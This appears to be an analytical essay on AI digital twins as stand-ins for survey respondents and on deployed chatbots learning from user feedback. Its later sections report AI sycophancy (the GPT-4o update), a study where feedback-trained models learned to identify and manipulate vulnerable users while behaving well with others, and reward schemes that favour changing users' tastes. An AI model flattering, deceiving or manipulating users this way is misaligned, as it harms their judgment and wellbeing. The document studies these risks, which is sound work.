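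If the assistant makes those rejections by predicting which houses residents would rate highest, it may never test the ones it knows least about. Its designers could tell it to include some unusual houses to learn more. But residents would have to spend a year in an arrangement that might well fail, so the town should ask whether they are willing. Residents regain some of the choice if they can refuse, and if they can also suggest alternatives, they are exploring again, with an assistant that knows much more than they do.

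Mill also argued that society benefits when many people choose for themselves. He admitted that few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others copied them. Since nobody can reliably identify those few in advance, it makes sense to leave many people free to try. With liberty, he wrote, there are "as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals". He also warned that custom can allow change, provided everyone changes together. An assistant that sent new advice to every household on the same night would produce this kind of change, leaving no household doing things the old way for comparison.

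People can learn from experiments they didn't choose. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, describes how the factory owner Robert Owen ran the mill village of New Lanark. Owen saw that better-housed and better-educated workers would produce more, and he postponed child labour so that children could go to school. The village was very profitable, so a powerful person with good ideas can make a top-down experiment work, at least by some measures. But Owen published no data that would let others judge it. He also took the workers' place in the social order for granted, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal whether they could have run the mill themselves. Later in life, he turned to smaller communities organised from below.

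Mill had been the subject of such an experiment himself. Schliesser, drawing on work by Elizabeth Anderson, recounts that Mill's father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's principles, and that Mill then went through a personal crisis that Bentham's theories could not remedy. A weekly rating would have recorded the crisis as a very low score, but Mill used it to work out what the theory was missing, and he needed a different idea of what made life good in order to recover.

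## Tests of AI models as stand-ins for human respondents

When a question depends on how people would respond, someone has to ask them unless a model can predict their answers. A town with such a model could test thousands of designs for a shared house on simulated residents and build only the few they liked best. Researchers have tested two kinds of stand-in. A digital twin is a language model that is given data about a particular person and asked to answer as that person would. A simulated sample is a group of invented respondents, often described only by traits such as age, income and political party.

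### Favourable results

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known digital twins, which are AI simulations of specific people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also twice took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with two weeks in between. A language model then read each person's interview and predicted their survey answers. It could often infer answers that the person hadn't stated. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

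In an early version of *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), digital twins with both interview and survey data matched people's answers 86 percent as often as people matched their own. In a revised version with the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, the twins were right 72.8 percent of the time and people repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time, a ratio of about 92 percent.

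Those percentages make the twins look somewhat better than they are. Someone who knew nothing about the individuals and always gave the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3 percent of the time, which is 75 percent of people's own consistency. The interviews and surveys helped the model close about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is still a substantial gain. Three of the study's authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

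In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions and built an AI twin of each person from most of their answers. The twins then predicted the remaining answers, which came from a pricing study and classic experiments on how people reason and choose. Closer predictions score higher, so a twin that answers 3 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 6 gets 50 percent. The twins averaged 71.7 percent. People who answered the same questions again weeks later scored 81.7 percent, and random guesses would have scored 59.2 percent.

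The twins fully reproduced eight of the 15 known effects that appeared in the human answers. In one experiment they failed to reproduce, people considered a flu with a 10 percent chance of killing those who caught it, and a vaccine that prevented the flu but had a 5 percent chance of killing those who took it. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of twins.

Models do better at predicting how a population will react on average. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. An effect is how much a change in what people read or see shifts their average answer. The researchers had GPT-4 respond as a representative sample of Americans would. Many of the studies were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so it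 couldn't have learned those results from the published papers. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. This is the strongest evidence here that a model can anticipate human responses it hasn't read about.

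### What the twins get wrong

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the twins from Twin-2K-500 a harder test by inviting the people they were modeled on back for 19 new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. The twins were 74.8 percent accurate. A model given only each person's demographic details scored 74.6 percent, and one given no information about the person scored 73.4 percent.

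The extra data helped more with telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which would be 1 if the twins ranked everyone perfectly and 0 if they did no better than chance. It averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. The twins' average answers were also off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculated that a researcher could estimate the average about as well by asking ten real people.

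The paper describes five distortions. The twins stayed too close to the model's default answer and, when they departed from it, relied too much on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for richer, better-educated and politically moderate people. They leaned towards certain opinions, such as accepting hiring algorithms more readily than their human counterparts did. They also knew more and reasoned better than the people they were meant to represent.

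On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did. This smaller spread can hide a minority who would hate something. Suppose residents rate a house 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 67 in 1,000 fall below 4. If the twins had the right average but only 63 percent of the spread, which is typical for these studies, only about 9 in 1,000 of their ratings would fall below 4. A town that relied on them would badly underestimate how many people would hate the house.

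Newer models and better data have reduced some of these problems. On survey questions, the answers from Park and colleagues' latest twins had 87 percent of the spread of human answers. In the same example, that would produce about 42 of the 67 low ratings. Seven of the eight distortions they measured were roughly half as large as with demographics alone. Pew Research Center, which conducts large human surveys, notes that studies have found AI worse at representing Republican views than Democratic ones, but Park and colleagues' twins showed almost no partisan lean. Excessive rationality was harder to correct. In games played for real money, the interviews and surveys made the twins no better at predicting people's choices.

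Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, help explain how a twin can seem accurate while capturing little about the individual. They split each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If residents rate a garden 7 on average and one man rates it 4, his deviation is −3. A twin that answers 7 for everybody is wrong about him but close for most people, so it scores well without using any information about individuals. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone beat the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

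The average human answer has an advantage as a baseline, because researchers can calculate it only by asking people the question. The comparison therefore shows that the models are bad at predicting individuals' answers, but it doesn't show that they are bad at predicting averages. In Peng and colleagues' data, the models' average answers to 133 questions had a correlation of 0.77 with the human averages.

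In Twin-2K-500, people answered some questions twice, and Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61 percent of the variance in individual deviations was stable. Nearly all of this stable part was specific to the question. For example, a man might like the garden less than his neighbours do but like the food more. The model recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent. The model recovered about a quarter on ten questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1 percent on 29 other questions.

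Training a model on human answers can make its simulated answers more realistic as a group without making them more accurate for individuals. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected data from 210 experiments and trained a model on 170 of them. On the other 40, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26 percent better than before training. Ahn and colleagues examined a model trained this way and found that its predictions explained less than 2 percent of the variance in individual deviations. In Peng and colleagues' data, similar training widened the twins' spread from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the twins then captured less than half as much of the question-specific differences between people as they had before.

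### How many people a model can replace

Wang and colleagues define statistical substitutability as the number of human respondents a model's predictions can replace while allowing a valid conclusion about people. This number depends on the question as well as the model, and researchers still need some human answers to correct the predictions.

For example, suppose a model predicts how each of a town's 10,000 older residents would rate a new house, and the average prediction is 8.0. Interviewers then ask 100 of these residents, who give an average rating of 6.5. The model had predicted an average of 7.8 for the same 100 people, so it was 1.3 too high. Subtracting this error from 8.0 gives a corrected estimate of 6.7.

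The correction removes the model's average error, however large it is. But the town could have ignored the model and used the interviewers' average of 6.5. The corrected figure is 0.2 higher because the model's average prediction was 0.2 lower for the 100 people interviewed than for the whole town. If the model can tell enthusiasts from sceptics, the interviewers probably happened to pick too many sceptics, and adding 0.2 improves the estimate. Otherwise, the 0.2 is noise and makes the estimate worse.

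Researchers therefore give the predictions a weight, λ, that reflects how informative they are:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for everyone) + average of (answer − λ × prediction) among the people asked

A weight of 0 leaves out the model's predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the 6.7 in the example. With the best weight, how much the predictions help depends on r, the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people.

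With no model, the average of n people's answers has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of individual answers. With unlimited predictions, the first term in the formula has no sampling error. All the uncertainty then comes from the people asked, and the best weight reduces it to σ²(1 − r²)/m when there are m of them. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of people needed for the same precision:

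m = n(1 − r²)

| Correlation between predictions and answers (r) | People needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 |
| 0.2 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 20 |

Because the correlation is squared, a model with a weak one can replace almost no human respondents. At the average correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, a model would replace 40 people in 1,000. At 0.5, which is high for these studies, it would replace only 250.

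People's own inconsistency also limits how far twins can reduce the number of people needed. If 61 percent of the variance in deviations is stable, a twin that captured everything stable about each person would reach a correlation of about 0.78, and the researchers would still need about 390 people, mainly to check the twins. A town that already trusted its twins could skip the check, but it would be relying on the results of earlier checks, which may no longer hold once people have changed.

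Wang and colleagues' first evaluation used 12 experimental comparisons from Twin-2K-500. When an experiment compares two groups, the correlation within each group matters, because the twins must predict who will answer higher or lower than others who saw the same version. The median correlation was 0.028, at which the twins would replace fewer than one person in 1,000.

One of these experiments described the same choice in terms of either gains or losses. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. But within each version, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. Even so, those twins would be more useful after correction with human answers than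 the twins in the gain-loss experiment.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether twins could make up the shortfall in a hypothetical study that had recruited only 90 percent of its intended participants. That would require a correlation of about 0.32. They ran this test 500 times for each comparison at the study's actual size, and the twins never made up the shortfall.

The second evaluation should have been easier, because it concerned how much Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility, and the models knew which party each person supported. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22. The models' predictions reduced the variance by at most 6.9 percent, equivalent to saving about 7 interviews in 100. Giving the models fuller descriptions of people did not reliably help.

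Other twins might do considerably better, since Wang and colleagues' first evaluation used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 for twins based on Claude Opus 5.5. By the same formula, those twins would replace about 400 people in 1,000. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the reported figure estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes rather than recorded answers.

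Unlimited predictions are also hard to get, because each of these twins needs a real person who has already given a long interview. If researchers have only as many extra twins as human answers, variance falls by half as much as it would with unlimited predictions. The interviews may still be worth the cost if researchers can reuse the twins for many questions.

Simulated people can also help researchers decide what to ask real ones. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had 12 social scientists try simulated participants. The scientists found them useful for piloting a study before recruiting anyone, but not as a substitute for human evidence. For this purpose, a model's ability to rank options matters more than its ability to tell individuals apart.

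If a town had 100 house designs whose average ratings followed a bell curve, the best design would typically be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A model whose predictions correlated 0.85 with those ratings would pick a design about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, without anyone visiting a house. This is optimistic because the 0.85 comes from very different experiments, and a model may rank similar houses less accurately. But it suggests that models could save people from trying many poor designs, even if they can't replace many of the people who judge the good ones.

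### Moral and aesthetic judgments

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) recounts that Dillion and colleagues (2023) found a correlation above 0.9 between people's moral judgments and a model's. Schröder and colleagues (2025) later reworded moral scenarios so that they looked almost the same but meant something different. People changed their ratings to fit the new meaning, while the models mostly gave nearly the same ratings. A high correlation on familiar scenarios may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would judge unfamiliar ones.

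Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate "twins" of real people in five published experiments, including ones on how a person's intentions affect judgments of harm, how people react to unfairness, and whether people are more willing to harm someone described as less than human. The relative sizes of the five effects were close to the real ones, with a correlation of 0.92, though five effects are too few to establish much. The twins' effects were also too large, typically by a factor of almost five. In the dehumanisation experiment, neither the real participants nor the twins whose data included interviews showed a clear effect. Twins built from demographics alone showed a significant effect, and twins built from surveys alone showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

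Models may also judge more consistently than people. In one of Toubia and colleagues' experiments, people approved more of a doctor's decision to operate when the operation had succeeded. The twins approved of the decision whether the operation succeeded or failed. Some philosophers would say the twins judged better, because the doctor couldn't know the outcome in advance. That might be a reason to ask a model for moral advice, but it makes the model worse at predicting whom people will blame.

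A similar weakness appears outside surveys. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used models to predict the results of 276 experiments on people's behaviour in everyday settings. The predictions were right 78 percent of the time, but they were often much less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Peng and colleagues likewise found weaker correlations on questions where one answer would make a person look good. The twins tended to give that answer. This would matter in a care home, where staff most need to hear the complaints that residents are reluctant to make.

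The most direct test of taste is in *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used ratings from 500 users of the film-rating site MovieLens. GPT-4.1-mini was given each user's ratings of one set of films and predicted their ratings of 250 others. For each film, the correlation between predicted and real ratings was calculated across users, and the average was 0.35. It rose to 0.41 when the model also saw the user's ratings of the other films in the test.

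Fan and colleagues got a better result by using the twins' ratings to learn which films tend to appeal to the same people, then applying that pattern to the users' real ratings. This raised the correlation to 0.52, enough to replace roughly a quarter of the people in a survey. A model can therefore capture useful patterns in how tastes go together even when it imitates individuals poorly.

The method treats each film as one that nobody has rated, but the films had been out for years and the model's training data probably included a good deal about them. Predicting reactions to an entirely new kind of film would be harder. Ratings also don't show whether a model can predict how someone's taste will develop after they watch and compare many more films.

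### Questions nobody has asked and lives nobody has lived

Some evidence suggests that models do worse when they can't draw on well-known results. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared one system with real polls. The system came within 2.1 percentage points on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The authors' firm, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. But Peng and colleagues found something similar. Their digital twins strongly tended to accept a default option in a famous experiment, but not in a new experiment designed to test the same tendency.

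Other results are more encouraging. Many of the experiments that GPT-4 predicted had not been published when its training ended. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, closely matched the distribution of human answers to a set of new questions. About 3 in 100 answers would have had to change for the two distributions to match exactly. Models can therefore answer some new questions well, at least about populations and subjects that people have written about extensively.

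People can answer a new survey question without having had any new experience. Suppose a survey asks someone who has never lived in a shared house whether she would enjoy it. She has to imagine living there, and her "twin", an AI model built from an interview with her, predicts her answer. Even a perfect prediction would show only what she expects. If she moves in and a year in the house changes what she cares about, a twin built before the move may still reflect her old preferences.

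None of these studies tests whether a model can predict how people will respond to a situation that nobody has lived through. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their first evaluation doesn't show whether twins would work for genuinely new concepts or future interventions. The field experiments come closest to such a test, because people experienced what the researchers changed. But Chen, Hu and Lu took them from well-known economics papers, which the model may have read.

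Without human answers, it would be hard to know which simulation to trust. Cummins re-ran part of an influential study with 66 reasonable combinations of model, settings and background information. The correlation between the simulated and human results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Researchers can find the best combination by comparing each one with human data, but no such data would exist yet for a new way of living.

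In a proper test, before the first residents move in, researchers would record the model's predictions of how each resident will feel after a year, along with the residents' own expectations, and keep both sealed until the year was over. They would need to repeat this for dozens of different arrangements, because a model could easily be right about one by luck. If its predictions were consistently more accurate than the residents' expectations, a town could reasonably use the model to rule out some experiments in living.

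## Deployed systems that learn about people by trying things on them

A company with a popular chatbot can try things on its real users and see how they respond, so it doesn't need simulated people. This is the best case for AI exploration of human-grounded questions, because real people supply the ground truth and the company can run more trials in a day than a town with ten shared houses could run in a century.

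### Learning from users

The simplest method is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to a new version or the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tries a new model on a small number of ChatGPT users before launch, then looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they use the model.

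Developers also build people's choices into the training itself. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, and use the replies to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one answer scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73 percent. Once the scores fit people's recorded choices, the reward model replaces people in the usual reinforcement-learning loop, and the language model can be trained on millions of answers without anyone reading them.

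This saves much human effort, but it can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. Suppose people pick the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 60 percent of the time. The formula scores the flattering answer 0.41 higher. Training favours whatever scores higher, so unless another reward opposes it, the model will drift towards flattering people every time, even in the 40 percent of cases where they would have chosen the plainer answer.

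Corrections carry more information than ratings because they contain a better answer. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used corrections to train a model that suggests code to programmers at Tencent Cloud. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the text on either side of the gap it would fill. Once the programmer moves on, the software treats whatever is in the gap as the right answer, whether the programmer accepted, edited or ignored the suggestion. A second language model trims this code to a useful length, and a filter removes faulty examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0 to 37.6 percent.

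These are large gains, but a programmer may accept code that isn't very good. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final version is sometimes a quick workaround. By the end, the model was writing 38 percent of the code in a typical session, so part of what counted as the programmers' answer was the model's own unchanged suggestion.

Programmers at least have to make their code run. Many creative and subjective tasks have no single correct answer, and for these Dong and colleagues suggest treating the user's final choice as the standard. Someone who sends her sister an AI-drafted letter has made a final choice, but she has no test she can run to find out if it was the wrong letter.

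### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to improve the use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

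OpenAI's tests before launch generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the positive results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

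The A/B test probably measured whether people liked the model at first. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The testers who noticed something were experienced designers who knew how the company wanted its models to behave, so they had a standard that didn't come from the trial. User feedback then helped expose the problem within days. People can evidently correct such a system quickly when it changes suddenly and they remember the old version. They would find it much harder to notice a change spread over three years.

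An average can also hide harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. If such tactics raised approval among those users by 30 percentage points, overall approval would rise by 0.6 points, and an A/B test would show a slight improvement.

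Real users sometimes approve of risky conversations too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions received more thumbs-up than average. The ratings can't show how many of these users were harmed, because the classifiers mostly measured risk.

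### How agreeable AI affects judgment

Controlled experiments can show more directly how an AI's agreement affects people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. The AI endorsed what some of them had done but not what the others had done. On a seven-point scale, those it endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the answers about 9 percent higher and their own likelihood of returning to the model 13 percent higher.

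A company that relied on those ratings would choose the version that left people less willing to reconcile. But the experiment had no neutral condition, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the agreeable AI making people more stubborn rather than the other AI making them more contrite.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group that talked to no AI. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary AI, to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or to none.

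The ordinary AI was fairly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, the AI brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had predicted that the AI would push these people apart. The AI also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't push them significantly further apart than no chat did, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

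So an agreeable AI can still tell people things they hadn't considered, and users don't always want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite Rathje and colleagues (2025), who found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised political issues. People may be easier to sway about a quarrel with a friend, where they badly want to be right.

The convergence is harder to interpret when no answer is correct. If two people planned to give a stranger very different amounts, but gave similar amounts after talking to the same AI, each may have learned something useful, or both may have moved towards the AI's view. Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't measure the quality of such decisions directly, although people felt more confident about them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, chatbots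 instructed to persuade from a political stance shifted people's attitudes significantly, though some people with more extreme views seemed to become more fixed in them.

### When the trial changes the taste

Talking to an AI may change how much someone wants to talk to one, so an AI that tries to measure this desire through conversation may also alter it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Participants made that choice immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted.

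*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes longer randomised trials, with 3,534 people in total, that varied how relationship-seeking an AI model was. Over four weeks of exposure to relationship-seeking AI, how much people wanted to continue diverged from how much they liked the experience, and their psychological and social health showed no discernible benefit. A company that only counted return visits would not have detected either result.

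Making a choice can change a person's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after picking it, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain. Few people have firm preferences about a kind of house that nobody has lived in. A trial is therefore most likely to create the preference it measures when the question is new, which is also when old evidence is least useful.

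Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express the problem mathematically. In their model, a person's state of mind, θ, determines the reward R that each of the system's actions, a, earns. The actions can in turn change θ. One natural way to score the system is to add up the person's judgments as they occur:

total = R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

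Suppose an AI assistant plans a care home resident's evenings for two months. At first the resident rates an evening of cards with her neighbours at 6 and an evening of television at 4. A month of television would raise her rating of television to 9 and lower her rating of cards to 3, while a month of cards would change neither rating.

| Taste used to judge both months | Cards throughout | Television throughout |
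|---|---|---|
| Her taste at the time | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Her taste at the start | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Her taste at the end | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

If the score uses her taste at the time, the assistant scores higher by changing what she wants than by providing it. Training favours the plan with the higher total, so the assistant doesn't need to intend to manipulate her. The advantage grows by 3 points with every further month. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of simple cases, if the new taste yields a higher average reward, this scoring always favours influence once the period is long enough.

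Judging the outcome by her taste at the end makes television look better still. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human ratings resembles this method, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Judging by her taste at the start favours cards, but it would hold her to that taste even if she later had good reasons to change. An assistant that looked only one month ahead would also choose cards. But looking only a short way ahead fails in other cases, such as clickbait, which attracts people today and disappoints them later.

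Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of the most cautious permits a plan only if it is at least as good as having no assistant, judged by every taste the person might come to have. If the resident would have played cards without the assistant, no other plan passes, so the assistant can do nothing for her.

The numbers don't show that television is the wrong choice. Every figure in the table could be the same if the assistant had instead signed her up for a choir that embarrassed her in the first month and delighted her in the second. Most people would then be glad it had. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples and conclude that someone has to judge which influences are acceptable.

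Deployed systems also may not act on the incentive the model describes. Training that scores one reply at a time can't reward a reply for changing a person's taste when the benefit comes a month later. The GPT-4o update may only have catered to people's existing liking for agreement.

Later work has added possible limits and extended the model to whole populations. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should improve people's well-being only in ways those people would later endorse and that don't set their immediate wants against their deeper values. They offer this as a sketch, and much of what it requires would be hard to measure.

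Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants keep a running picture of their values and pull them towards it. Because the picture comes from the past, it slows people down when the world changes. For a single user and a steadily changing world, the distance by which the user's values trail behind is

lag = speed of change × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

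where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast its picture updates, and w is how fast the user learns from the world. With the paper's default values (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), the lag is twice what it would be with no pull. If α is 0.5, it is six times as long. Yet the gap between the user and the assistant's picture doesn't depend on α at all, so the assistant seems just as well suited to its user as before. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

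A faster update greatly shortens the lag. With λ raised to 1 and α still at 0.1, the lag is only 10 percent longer than with no pull. The pessimistic result also assumes that the assistant offers people only their own past. An assistant that told them how the world had changed would raise w and could shorten the lag.

### Asking later, asking others, measuring something else

One remedy is to ask people later. Some users in the study by Sharma and colleagues sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and regretted it almost at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". They might have rated these messages as successes while drafting them, but would not have done so the next day. However, most of the users who had come to believe distorted accounts of reality, such as conspiracy theories, kept believing them. Asking later helps when the system's influence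 wears off, but if the influence lasts, the later judgment is also a product of the system, like the resident's 9 for television. For later judgments to serve as a check on the system, people would need some independence from it, perhaps from a few months without it or from friends who had never used it.

Comparing users with people who don't use the system depends more obviously on independent people. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's tastes develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, but a randomly chosen group that goes without the system can show what would have happened on average. Conlon and Schwardmann used such a group to find an effect that most experts had not expected. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar experiment in which people who lost access to Facebook before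 the 2018 US elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

The group doesn't have to be large. Researchers would need about 325 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between two averages. Keeping those people unexposed is harder. The no-chat group in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment went without AI for only one decision, and some of its members probably used AI every week. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so even someone who avoids it will have friends, colleagues and a doctor who use it. A few hundred people can show that a taste has shifted, but they are probably too few to explore much of what the system has overlooked.

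Companies could also measure what happens to people instead of what they approve of. The four-week trials measured psychological and social health and found no gain to match people's wish to continue. Where a question has a correct answer, as in some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, this remedy needs no independent opinions. It is less decisive for personal matters. Records could show whether two friends were still speaking six months after a quarrel, but some friendships are better ended, and somebody has to judge whether this was one of them. Well-being questionnaires rely on self-reports, so a system could improve the scores just by lowering people's expectations of friendship.

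### Other people change our tastes too

Parents, teachers, advertisers and novelists have always changed what people want. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns do this deliberately, often with good reason. In an experiment with 801 people who imagined themselves in a conflict, Cheng and colleagues found that an agreeable reply had much the same effect on people's judgment whether they thought a human or an AI wrote it. So the mere fact that an AI helped form a taste is little reason to treat that taste as spoiled.

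AI systems seem to agree with people more than other people do. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the update, and that a single default can't suit all of them. Television also reached huge audiences, but AI systems can respond to each person individually.

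The common source may matter more than the size of the audience. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) uses the phrase "manufactured consensus" for the risk that chatbots with a single persona shape many people's opinions, and notes that most larger models lean slightly to the left. Personal assistants like those Tomašev and colleagues model would instead hold each user to that user's own past, so people would stay different from one another but change more slowly.

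Suppose 1,000 older people in a town ask the same assistant whether to move into a shared house, and they all follow its mistaken advice. Surveying them couldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all have made the same choice. To find it, the town would need to compare them with people who got advice elsewhere.
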